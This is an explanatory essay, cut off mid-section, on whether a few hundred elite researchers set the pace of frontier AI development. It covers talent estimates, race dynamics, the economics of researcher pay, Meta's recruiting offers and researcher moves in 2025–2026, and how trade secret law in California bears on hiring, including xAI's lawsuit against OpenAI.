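# How the AI race would run if frontier progress depended on a few hundred researchers

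## The claim that a few hundred researchers set the pace

Many people in and around the leading AI companies believe that a few hundred researchers set the pace of progress in AI. The belief is about frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the best capability available at the time. American frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Chinese companies trying to catch up with them include ByteDance and Moonshot AI.

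Frontier developers need compute, the computing power used to train models, serve them to customers and run research experiments. Engineers measure a training run by its number of arithmetic operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) describes compute as a key driver of AI progress and forecasts 10 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. If this forecast is right, a scale that only a handful of models reach today will be common in four years, and a developer that wants to stay at the frontier will have to keep buying compute. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reported that the company had computing commitments of $637 billion.

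Researchers decide how to use the chips at each stage of building a model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of data, mostly by predicting what comes next in a text. In post-training, researchers use examples, feedback and practice problems to turn the raw model into something that can hold a conversation or write software. At both stages they choose how large the model should be, in what proportions to mix the data, and which of many small tricks to use. They call the whole set of choices a recipe. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a 2026 article by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, puts the computing cost of one full experiment on a large model at tens of millions of yuan, sometimes over a hundred million. A wrong choice can therefore cost more than several researchers earn in a year, which makes people who have already seen that choice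 fail at scale very valuable. Much of what they know is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and find hard to write down.

The work also takes long preparation. A venture capitalist writing in *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary, compared it to science more than to expert craft. Staff manage clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, know in detail how the hardware behaves, and often need a doctoral-level background, which a company cannot produce quickly.

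### What a race between developers means

A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to match its present capability. Suppose developer A is six months ahead of developer B, and A's staff want two extra months to test a new model for dangerous behaviour. A can run the tests and still release four months ahead. With a lead of one month, the same tests would put A a month behind. A may then cut the tests short even though everyone at the company would prefer to run them, and B, expecting this, has the same reason to hurry. "Race dynamics" refers to the way rivals' fear of losing changes how fast they develop AI and how much care they take. Because the effect comes from fear, it can appear even where a developer has misjudged how close its rivals are.

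As the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but it will not adopt the rest of a package of proposals for slowing frontier development unless the whole industry does. By his reading, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to build AI systems that improve AI. In both cases the company's choice depends on what it thinks others will do.

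How long a company's lead lasts depends on what the lead consists of. The company keeps its chips and power contracts when employees leave, but if the lead depends on what two hundred people know, those people can resign and take their knowledge to a competitor. The number of such people therefore matters to the race as a whole, as well as to recruiting.

### Who makes the claim, and how many people they mean

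The Brookings figure came from an unnamed "accomplished AI technologist", who once said that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The article added that the number had since grown. In 2025, eight industry sources gave Reuters estimates ranging from "a few dozen to around a thousand", in a report carried by Gulf Times. The entrepreneur Naveen Rao spoke of "only a couple hundred people in the world", but the quote appears in an opinion essay in The Blaze, which is a weak source for a number.

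Chinese recruiters give similar numbers for China alone. York, a headhunter, told 36Kr that about 200 people in the country could lead large-scale pretraining. When ByteDance began recruiting core researchers in 2024, its target list had a few hundred names at most. Another headhunter said each large company has ten to twenty people whose moves the whole industry notices. The same article, in Wallstreetcn, also reports that recruiters tell Chinese researchers in California they can stay at OpenAI as one of several hundred top researchers or come home and run the whole operation. If the recruiters are right about OpenAI, that company alone would account for Rao's entire worldwide total.

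Nobody has counted the researchers who set the pace. The claim rests on impressions, and many of the people who offer them benefit when talent looks scarce. Headhunters earn fees from recruiting it, and venture capitalists raise money for start-ups whose main asset is a team. *Why the AI Race Hinges on Elite Talent* (2025), from the law firm Goodwin, reasonably argues that success takes both compute and people who can use it efficiently, but it carries a notice that it may count as advertising. Reuters described the idea that a very small number of individuals can make or break a model as a belief.

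The most prominent dissent comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has been on both sides. In late 2023 he wrote admiringly of "10,000x engineer/researchers", people ten thousand times as effective as the average. In August 2025 he told CNBC that companies were betting that a "medium-sized handful of people" would find the few ideas still missing. Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*, reports that Altman himself thought companies could find many thousands of capable people, and that there were probably tens or hundreds of thousands in the world. Altman also had an interest in making top researchers seem easy to find, because Meta was then making very large offers to OpenAI's staff.

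York's estimate of 200 and Altman's estimate of 200,000 count different groups. York was counting people who could take charge of a very large training run now, which in practice means people with experience of one. Only a few companies own enough chips to offer that experience, and each run has room for only a few people in command, so the number of big runs limits York's total, however many gifted people there are outside. Altman was counting people who could do the work if given the chance. Both estimates could be roughly right. If so, much of the scarcity comes from a lack of positions, and companies that buy more compute and let newcomers use it will have more experienced people to choose from after a few years.

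Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, including salespeople and lawyers, on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). If 300 researchers set the pace for the entire industry and all of them worked at Anthropic, they would make up less than 6% of its staff. *Anthropic招股书里的秘密* (梁, 2026), a Chinese analysis of the company's prospectus, gives earlier headcounts of about 940 at the end of 2024 and 178 in 2023. Anthropic was already releasing its own Claude models in 2023, so a couple of hundred staff were once enough to take part in the race. This does not show that the same number would be enough now, or that those particular 178 people were essential.

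Investors have backed the claim with money. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded a rival called Thinking Machines Lab. When Reuters wrote about the company in 2025, it had about 60 people and no product, but it was close to completing a record first funding round on the strength of its team.

### Small, hard to replace, portable

People who say that a few hundred researchers set the pace usually mean that the group is small, that its members are hard to replace, and that what makes them useful moves with them when they change jobs. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

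A group can be small without setting the pace of progress. Suppose twelve people at a developer supervise each big training run because the control room has twelve chairs. Four hundred colleagues have the same training and could replace them tomorrow, so a resignation would not slow the developer. It would not help a competitor either, because what the twelve know best is in-house software that no other company uses.

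If frontier work took 5,000 specialists, each of whom needed three years to master machinery specific to one company, they would be hard to replace. Each departure would leave the company with a three-year gap. But the group would be large, and a rival that hired one of them would get a beginner, because their skills would be useless elsewhere.

A developer's advantage can be portable even when no employee is hard to replace. Suppose the whole advantage is a one-page discovery about how to mix training data, and all 5,000 employees have read it. A new recruit could learn it in an afternoon, and any employee could explain it to a competitor just as quickly.

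Real companies are messier, and they can change these properties by spending money. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not, and a developer can raise it by hiring more people than it needs. A ByteDance employee told 36Kr that the company's model division keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that if a competitor hires away one whole team, the other can take over. The division lost nearly 70 core technical staff in a year. The employee said that even departures from central posts have no noticeable effect, though employees of a company that is losing staff to competitors tend to say so.

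Researchers can't take everything they need with them when they move. Research programmes rely on trust, institutional knowledge and teams that have worked together for a long time, as Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* observed in August 2026, and a single recruit brings little of that. A recruit's know-how is also much less useful without chips. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, told Reuters that OpenAI's offer was not the best one financially, and that he chose it because the company was willing to commit both people and compute to the work. Researchers who leave to found a company need compute too. According to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025), training a frontier-sized model cost hundreds of millions of dollars by late 2025, and the cost was heading towards a billion.

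### Which consequences need which properties

A bidding war needs a group that is both small and hard to replace. If there were plenty of suitable people, a developer that was outbid for one would hire another. Rivals will pay more for someone who brings useful knowledge, but bidding can go on without that because weakening a competitor is itself worth paying for in a race. One insider at a large Chinese technology company described to 36Kr a plan to approach the ten most important people at a competitor, hire those who were willing, and help the others find investors for start-ups of their own. Either outcome would weaken the competitor.

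Know-how can spread from one developer to another as long as people can take it with them when they change jobs. One departure is enough, even if the old employer fills the vacancy quickly. Know-how is less likely to spread when few people have it, because a company can watch over and reward thirty people who know a secret far more easily than three thousand.

Researchers who want their employer to test a model for longer, or not to release it, have leverage if they are hard to replace and can realistically leave. Management can wait them out if they can't leave, or let them go if they are easy to replace. The Brookings author, who thinks AI researchers may be the most powerful workforce in modern history, concedes that some have resigned over a company's direction only for others to take their place, "often with similar ideas". Executives also keep control of the training budget. Researchers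 may be able to leave because they have an offer from another developer, which is more likely when their skills are portable, or because they have enough savings to live on. A large group can have leverage too, since several hundred employees who threaten to walk out together can be as hard to replace as one genius, provided that they stay united.

### The talent-limited and compute-limited cases

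In the talent-limited case, a few hundred hard-to-replace researchers set the pace of frontier progress. This definition leaves open how portable their knowledge is, so it might leak constantly or hardly at all. In the compute-limited case, access to compute sets the pace, and competent researchers are replaceable.

One way to tell whether talent or compute limits the race is to ask whether a developer would finish its next model sooner with thirty of a rival's best researchers or with a tenth more compute. The researchers would help more if talent were the limit, but if compute were, they would spend much of their time waiting for chips, and the extra compute would help more.

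Developers want both compute and skilled people. Anthropic listed both among the uses for the money from its share sale, 梁 reports. In the first half of 2026 it spent about $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure and, according to EconoTimes, $3.15 billion on personnel. The ratio of nearly three to one does not show that compute is the limit, because a company can spend most of its money on one input and still be waiting for another. Identifying the limit requires estimating how much sooner the next model would arrive with a little more of each.

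Whether a few hundred researchers set the pace may also change within a few years. Some researchers told Axios that they have a shrinking period in which to earn a premium for their expertise, because they expect AI systems to take over more of the work of building AI. If they are right, a shortage of talent could limit the race when a researcher signs a four-year contract but stop limiting it before the contract ends.

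## Bidding wars over a fixed pool of researchers

In the talent-limited case, nobody can train more of the researchers who matter in the time it takes to build the next few models. A company can still get more of them by paying more, but it has to hire them from other companies, so the bidding raises researchers' pay without increasing their total number.

### Why extra money can end up in wages

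Economists have studied the same problem in public funding for science. Most spending on research and development goes on salaries, and higher wages bring in few extra scientists. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American wage data and found that a significant part of government research money went into higher pay, particularly in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research policy works may be 30 to 50% too high. Companies that got no government money had to pay the higher wages too, so public funding crowded out some private research.

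*Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* (Romer, 2001) expresses research spending as E = N × w, where N is the number of scientists and w is their average wage. If N cannot change, w has to rise in proportion to E. Suppose 300 researchers earn $5 million each, or $1.5 billion in all. If their employers double the budget to $3 billion, each researcher earns $10 million, but there are still 300 of them. A manager at one company may not notice that the total hasn't changed, because that company's team may well have grown.

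The supply of researchers is rarely completely fixed. If a 1% rise in wages brings in e% more researchers, then N grows in proportion to w^e and total spending in proportion to w^(1 + e). If e is 0.25, doubling the budget brings in about 15% more researchers and raises wages by about 74%. If e is 1, the same doubling raises both by about 41%.

Romer thought the supply of American scientists responded weakly partly because students did not know what they could earn. When a research assistant asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering for information, none sent figures on their graduates' salaries, while seven of ten business schools did. AI no longer has this problem, because researchers' pay is widely reported. But there is still a shortage of places where a newcomer can help with a very large training run, and higher pay does not directly create more of them.

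Romer also assumed, for simplicity, that people are the only input to research. Anthropic spends far more on compute than on staff, so it could spend most of a larger budget on chips. The argument about wages applies only to the part of the budget that pays researchers.

### How a small edge becomes a large gap in pay

A fixed supply explains why pay rises for the whole group, but not why a few members earn many times more than colleagues with similar training. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) attributes much of the gap to the superstar effect, in which markets turn small differences in ability into very large differences in pay. The economist Sherwin Rosen described the effect in 1981.

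The effect occurs only when one person's work can reach a very large market and a larger number of slightly worse workers are a poor substitute for the best one. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the London Olympics by 0.12 seconds, and most people cannot name the runner who came second. An actor's film can reach any number of viewers, while a lorry driver can drive only one lorry at a time. In American wage data, an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for lorry drivers is 1.4.

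AI research meets the first condition because a handful of models serve nearly a billion ChatGPT users, so one researcher's improvement can reach all of them at once. Larger budgets also make the same improvement worth more. A researcher who cuts wasted computation by 1% saves $10 million on a billion-dollar training run but $1,000 on a $100,000 run, so the first employer can afford to pay far more for the same skill. Autor's lecture slides, *Superstars & Mediocrities* (2026), give the general result that wages need not be proportional to skill where employers cannot combine several workers into one better worker and have to match each worker to a job or a piece of capital.

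Epoch AI illustrates the second condition with a developer that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar draws insights from three of them, and a "merely very good" researcher draws insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers does not help much because they end up with the same two insights, so a developer that wants the third has to pay for the superstar.

This works only if the very good researchers all notice the same things. Suppose instead that each has an independent one-in-five chance of learning something from each experiment. Two of them together would then learn from 3.6 of the ten on average, more than the superstar does. Real colleagues probably fall somewhere in between, since people who trained in the same few places will partly overlap in what they notice. A superstar's value therefore depends on how alike the next-best researchers are. Epoch AI knows of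 no good way to measure even one researcher's quality.

Epoch AI's rough estimates of annual pay run from about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to more than $30 million for a superstar at a frontier developer, a ratio of about 600 to 1. The top figure comes from news reports. Even if it is right, Epoch AI warns that a hundredfold gap in pay need not reflect a hundredfold gap in ability. In its example, a superstar who is one and a half times as productive as the next researcher could still earn many times as much. Part of the gap may also exist because companies are paying for someone to manage a team or for knowledge of a rival's experiments, or because they misjudge how much quality matters.

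The warning weakens a common argument for the talent-limited case, that companies would not pay such sums unless a few people were irreplaceable. Companies might pay that much for a small advantage if it applied to an enormous budget. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that lost its superstar would still get two insights out of three.

### What two rivals would pay for the same person

Suppose developers A and B are racing for a $100 billion prize, and the loser gets nothing. Each has a 50% chance of winning. If one of B's researchers moves to A, A's chance rises to 50.1% and B's falls to 49.9%. A tenth of a percentage point of $100 billion is $100 million, so A would pay up to that much to hire her, and B would pay up to that much to keep her.

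If labs A and B bid against each other for a researcher who works at B, the price ends up close to $100 million whoever wins. If B keeps her, it has spent nearly $100 million and still has a 50% chance of winning the race. She does the same work as before, and the total amount of research has not changed.

The figure depends heavily on how easily B could replace her. If B could find someone almost as good, so that losing her reduced its chance of winning by only a hundredth of a percentage point, neither company would have reason to pay much more than $10 million above the replacement's salary. The figure also depends on the prize for second place. If the loser still earned $60 billion, winning would be worth only $40 billion more than losing, and the highest bid would be $40 million.

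宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a commentary on Chinese and American pay, argues that real employers set offers by asking how much they would lose if a competitor took the person. The size of an offer is therefore a poor guide to whether the recruit will stay.

In the example, $100 million is a fair price only if she stays until the race is over. *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, a 2025 essay from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, points out that athletes often sign long contracts, whereas AI companies employ researchers on short-term agreements, so a competitor can approach anyone at any time. B may have to pay again when developer C bids for her next year. An employer can protect itself by spreading the money over several years, but a competitor may then compensate the researcher for whatever she gives up by leaving.

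### Meta's offers in 2025

Meta released its Llama 4 model in 2025 to a poor reception. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding the company's AI research around a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

Meta made the largest payment, investing $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hiring its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new group. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) treats the investment as a way to recruit Wang and his best staff, but Meta also got 49% of Scale AI, so not all of the money was spent on recruiting. Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported that Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren came from OpenAI. By the end of June, Meta had reportedly hired at least 14 researchers from its competitors.

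How much Meta paid the researchers it hired is much less certain. The famous figure of $100 million came from Sam Altman. Quartz's *Sam Altman says Meta is dangling $100 million signing bonuses* reports that he said on his brother's podcast that Meta had made giant offers to many people at OpenAI, and that none of the best had accepted so far. *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Andrew Bosworth, who holds that post, told staff that Altman was "being dishonest". Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI for Meta with two colleagues, denied that they had received $100 million for signing and called the story "fake news", according to Asianet Newsable.

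The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, a 2025 newsletter article, cites a report in Wired that Meta had offered some new hires $100 million in total compensation. Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, was denying that this was a signing bonus, but he accepted that some people had received nine-figure offers. The difference matters a lot to recruits because a signing bonus arrives at once, while total compensation can depend on staying for years and on the share price.

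Reports of larger packages are less well supported. Fortune (2025) described offers of up to $300 million over four years, some worth over $100 million in the first year. Meta said that people had "misrepresented" the size and structure of its packages "all over the place", according to ACS, an Australian computing society's news site. Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's AI models team, reportedly got more than $200 million over several years. Oneindia reported that Matt Deitke, then 24, turned down $125 million and accepted $250 million after Zuckerberg met him in person. The highest reported figure was for Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab. Henrys reported that he refused a package that could have reached $1.5 billion over six years if he earned top bonuses and the shares did extraordinarily well. Meta called that description "inaccurate and ridiculous".

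None of these contracts is public, but even the smaller figures are far above normal pay. The median chief executive of a company in the S&P index received $17.1 million in 2024, according to The Inquirer (2025). If Pang's $200 million covered four years, he would have earned $50 million a year, about three times as much.

### How Meta's recruits fared

The Decoder reported that Ethan Knight quit the core team within weeks, and that Zhao had threatened to return to OpenAI and signed the paperwork. Two months into the hiring campaign, at least eight people had left the superintelligence group, according to a Business Insider count that Gizmodo relayed. Some were long-serving Meta employees, and Meta described the departures as normal.

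Pang stayed for about seven months. He left in early 2026, after OpenAI had pursued him for months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple* reports that his package depended on specific milestones, so Meta probably paid only part of the headline sum. Tulloch joined Meta after all, but *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he was leaving again in September 2026, having waited until Meta launched its Muse models.

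Meta kept recruiting. Luke Metz had left Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI earlier in 2026, and by August he was at Meta (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). But Meta also parted with the team from the start-up Virtue AI. A spokesperson said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*).

The rebuilt group's models had mixed results. Kan and colleagues found that the first, Muse Spark, released in April 2026, did worse on most benchmarks than two Chinese models released around the same time. They tested an improved version in July, thought it roughly as good as Anthropic's older Opus 4.6, and did not plan to switch any of their own work to it. In August, Gergely wrote in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that Meta was well ahead of Google's Gemini, and cited a ranking that put Muse Spark joint seventh in the world.

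It is hard to say how much of this the recruits achieved, because Meta also moved about 3,000 engineers into making practice tasks for its models and was building five data-centre sites of over a gigawatt each. Kan and colleagues argue that rebuilding a team slows a company at first, and that Meta now has a better chance than any other large cloud company of catching OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, Meta's first year is evidence against the strongest version of the claim about a few hundred researchers, in which a company with plenty of chips should reach the frontier quickly once it hires the right few dozen. Meta's chief financial officer has warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms" (Witman, 2026, *A 44-minute call and a memo*).

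### The moves of 2026

In June 2026, Google lost two of its best-known researchers within a day. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Gemini, Google's main AI model, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, went to Anthropic. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed Jumper, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Of the 29 researchers named on the AlphaFold2 paper, 13 have now left DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

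Google had already paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license the technology of Character.AI, the start-up Shazeer had co-founded, in a deal that brought him and his co-founder back. For that money, Google got less than two years of Shazeer's work, along with the licence and the co-founder. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and 宁明亮Seerning reports that Disney offered $20 million for some of its remaining licences. The company might have failed even if its founders had stayed, but their departure is unlikely to have helped the remaining employees.

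Lilian Weng moved from a start-up back to a large company. When she left Thinking Machines, which she had co-founded, she said the role was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, news came out that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve later ones. According to Axios, she was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year.

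Money was only part of the reason for such moves. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan about cash-heavy offers and the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. They also complained of low morale and said the laboratory had turned from open-ended science towards products. DeepMind had begun to hold back some sensitive papers for six months, and over the previous year it had moved most of the AlphaFold2 authors to other projects. Higher pay would have fixed little of this. In August, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and an employee for 27 years, left with three senior colleagues to found a start-up called Discovery Loop.

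### Whether the bidding is zero-sum

People often call this competition zero-sum, and they may be talking about the pay, the lead or the total amount of progress.

High pay for researchers is mostly a transfer. When Meta pays a researcher $100 million, the money moves from the company to the researcher and nothing is destroyed. But recruiting also uses up executives' time. Zuckerberg visited candidates at home, sometimes with homemade soup, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Meta also can't use the money for other things, such as more chips, more safety testing or a dividend.

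A lead is zero-sum between any two developers, because if A is four months ahead of B, then B is four months behind A. With more developers, one company's hire can also change the leads between others. Shazeer's move may have helped OpenAI against both Google and Anthropic, and also helped Anthropic against Google, though Anthropic did nothing. Hiring can also slow the frontier without changing a lead, as when two companies raid each other's teams and both finish their next model three months late.

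Bidding for researchers can raise or lower total progress. It raises progress when a researcher moves to a developer where her skill makes more difference. The researcher in Epoch AI's example gets one more insight from every ten experiments than her colleagues do. She would add one insight a year at a developer that can run ten large experiments a year, and five at a developer that can run fifty. If she moves from the first to the second and a colleague of ordinary ability takes over her old job, total progress rises by four insights a year with the same number of chips and researchers.

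Some of the researchers Meta recruited may have been better matched to their new employer. According to ACS, Zuckerberg reportedly told candidates that they would not have to worry about running out of resources, at a time when some OpenAI staff wanted more computing power than their company had. Kan and colleagues project that Meta will have more compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026. But a researcher who changes employers to own shares before a public offering may be no better matched than before. Even then, the knowledge that recruits bring with them can raise total progress.

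The disruption causes losses. The best evidence concerns senior engineers at Meta in 2026, who are paid far less than the top researchers. After Meta laid off a tenth of its staff and moved many others into making training data, it began offering shares worth between $400,000 and more than $1 million to engineers who resigned. Gergely confirmed three cases in which Meta offered more than $1 million to keep people who had offers from Anthropic. Two refused, and the third accepted but left for Anthropic a month later, giving up the shares.

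In another case, an engineer had decided to leave Meta for Google even though Google was offering less than Meta paid. Meta made a counter-offer, the engineer showed it to Google, and Google raised its own offer. The engineer still went to Google, so Meta's counter-offer changed only the engineer's pay. That extra pay was a transfer and did not reduce research. The surrounding work did suffer, with one engineer describing "almost zero productivity across teams", but much of that damage came from the layoffs and reassignments and would have happened without any bidding.

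A company can lose a lot of work when researchers move, even if its headcount barely changes. People in AI, a firm that analyses LinkedIn profiles, counted 778 research scientists who joined Meta in the year to August 2026 and 785 who left, a net loss of seven, as 宁明亮Seerning reports. If Meta lost one month of work for each arrival and departure, it lost about 130 years of work in total. The counts are approximate because the profiles are self-reported.

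Zeki Data, the British firm behind Nolan's figures, found a very different pattern, with three people joining Meta for every one who left. But that ratio is for 2025, before the layoffs, and Zeki also counted engineers. Meta also had trouble keeping staff before it made its huge offers. A survey published that June in Fortune (2025) found that Meta had retained 64% of the people it had hired over the previous two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic.

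For most moves, nobody outside the companies can tell whether a better match between researcher and employer outweighed the disruption. A move from a developer short of chips to one with plenty probably adds to total progress. The gains are harder to see when a researcher moves between two well-supplied developers every few months, and somebody has to take over the unfinished work each time.

### Whether high pay enlarges the pool

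The competition could also add to progress by attracting people from outside. Zeki found that research and engineering hiring across the sector had grown by 23% a year since 2022. Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, about seventy times the few hundred in the claim.

That larger pool is not fixed, but the small group at the top may still be, because many of the people who join one developer come from another. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150% in a year, and its median researcher had been there for only 0.8 years. Yet the average researcher at the frontier developers in the People in AI count had worked for more than a decade. This kind of growth gathers experienced people in one company but doesn't necessarily increase their total number.

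High pay is reaching beginners too. In China, doctoral interns in the most sought-after areas earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, about half of what they earned in a month two years earlier, Wallstreetcn reported in September 2026. One such intern, whose manager had promised him 3 million yuan a year after graduation, wanted to graduate at once. He may well start work sooner as a result, but students who leave early may not have learned to do independent research.

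The same article reported that, among established staff, an ordinary researcher now expected at least 2 million yuan a year, twice as much as a year earlier. The ten to twenty star researchers at each large company received more than 10 million yuan, and a few people at each received over 100 million yuan (about $14 million). In Israel, monthly salaries for AI researchers have reached 90,000 shekels plus share options, according to Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026).

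Most figures for researchers' pay come from recruiters or unnamed insiders. Share sales are better evidence of what staff have received. When OpenAI arranged for employees to sell shares in October 2025, more than 600 of them sold about $6.6 billion worth, an average of roughly $11 million each. Seventy-five of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. Much of this money was a reward for joining before the company's value rose, so it does not show what OpenAI would pay to hire the same people today.

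By November 2026 there were signs that part of the Chinese market had turned. Wei Xiaokang, a former head of recruiting at ByteDance and Meituan, said that the hundred best people in base models, the large general models that others build on, were now in oversupply. Some graduates with papers at leading conferences and internships at top model companies could not get interviews, according to 凤凰网's *前字节、美团招聘负责人：给顶尖大模型人才开1亿元年薪"不贵"* (2026). In 2023 and 2024, when many companies were building models, new doctoral graduates with no experience could earn 3 to 4 million yuan. Demand fell because fewer companies were left to bid for researchers, not because the researchers had become less able.

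When demand falls in a market with inelastic supply, as it did here, pay drops quickly because the number of researchers doesn't shrink to match. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) quotes another recruiter who thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford to spend heavily on pretraining. More than 100 senior people left the large internet companies in a year, some for competitors and others for start-ups or traditional industries. Elite specialists could still get 20 million yuan.

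Wei distinguished the few geniuses who open up new directions from the many excellent people who work out the details. He called 100 million yuan a year "not expensive" for top talent when training can cost tens of billions. If training costs 10 billion yuan, a person who makes it just 1% more efficient saves 100 million, enough to cover that salary. If Wei is right, the shortage in China has narrowed to a group much smaller than a few hundred. He expects at most seven or eight model companies to be left competing for these people in 2027.

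## How hiring carries knowledge from one developer to another

Suppose a researcher at developer A spends a year finding out that a promising way of mixing training data stops working in very large models. Developer B hires her a week before it would have tried the same mix, and saves the cost of the experiment. A loses her labour but keeps the finding, so both companies now have it. Economists call B's gain "learning by hiring".

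### What a recruit can lawfully take

American law lets the researcher use her skill, judgement and general experience with large training runs at B. She may not take A's documents or code. She also may not use or pass on A's trade secrets, meaning valuable information that A takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The ban on using or sharing trade secrets covers even those she carries only in her memory.

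Most tacit knowledge falls on the lawful side of this boundary. Someone who has watched several large runs may see a small bump in the error curve and sense whether to wait or restart from an earlier save. She probably could not write down a rule for this, and A would have trouble describing it to a court as information that A owns.

Knowledge of what failed is harder to classify. A general sense that certain methods disappoint at scale is ordinary experience. But the commentary to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for California's statute, says that the results of long and expensive research can be a trade secret even when they show only that a process will not work. A recruit who says "I wouldn't bother with that" therefore faces much less legal risk than one who recites the settings and results of forty failed runs. If a recruit just never proposes an experiment they know will fail,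 there is no evidence that they used what they learned at their old employer.

### Why California makes the boundary matter

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. Where courts enforce these agreements, a developer can keep a researcher from working for its rivals for, say, a year, without having to prove that she knows any particular secret. By the time she starts work elsewhere, much of her knowledge is out of date.

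California does not enforce non-compete agreements, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Its courts have also refused to block a move merely because the employee would inevitably use her old employer's secrets. A developer therefore has to rely on trade secret law and show that someone took or used something specific. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that hiring hundreds of a competitor's employees is not illegal in California, but that taking confidential documents and using them at the new company would be a problem (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026).

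Knowledge can also move before anyone changes jobs. Interviewers ask about a candidate's past work, which for a frontier researcher is mostly unpublished. Some Chinese candidates quietly describe how their team does things from the first interview onwards, according to Wallstreetcn, which calls interviews the most frequent channel for leaks of technical detail. A candidate who fails the interview, or who only wanted an offer to show her manager, may reveal as much as one who joins. A developer could therefore learn a good deal by interviewing several of a rival's researchers without hiring any, so counts of departures understate how much gets out.

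### xAI's suit against OpenAI

The clearest test of the boundary so far is a pair of lawsuits brought by xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, which makes the chatbot Grok. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about Grok to take to OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI. The complaint, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Musk’s xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025), alleged that OpenAI targeted people who knew xAI's source code and its methods for launching data centres, and induced them to break their confidentiality obligations.

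xAI pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026. In the passages quoted in MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026), she accepted that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees". But OpenAI was the only defendant, and xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI had induced anyone to steal, or that the recruits had used stolen secrets once they worked there.

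Eight departures to one competitor are weaker evidence of a plot if people are leaving anyway. All 11 of xAI's original co-founders had left by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026).

Lin gave xAI three weeks to amend its complaint, and xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate. OpenAI called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees. Lin refused it on the grounds that xAI should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). Investigating first is hard for a company in xAI's position, because the best evidence of what a rival did with a secret is in the rival's own files, which a plaintiff normally sees only if its complaint is not dismissed.

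The amended complaint relied heavily on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that OpenAI wanted secrets about Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. xAI said that OpenAI's own update could not compete on complex reasoning, and that OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which Li understood well.

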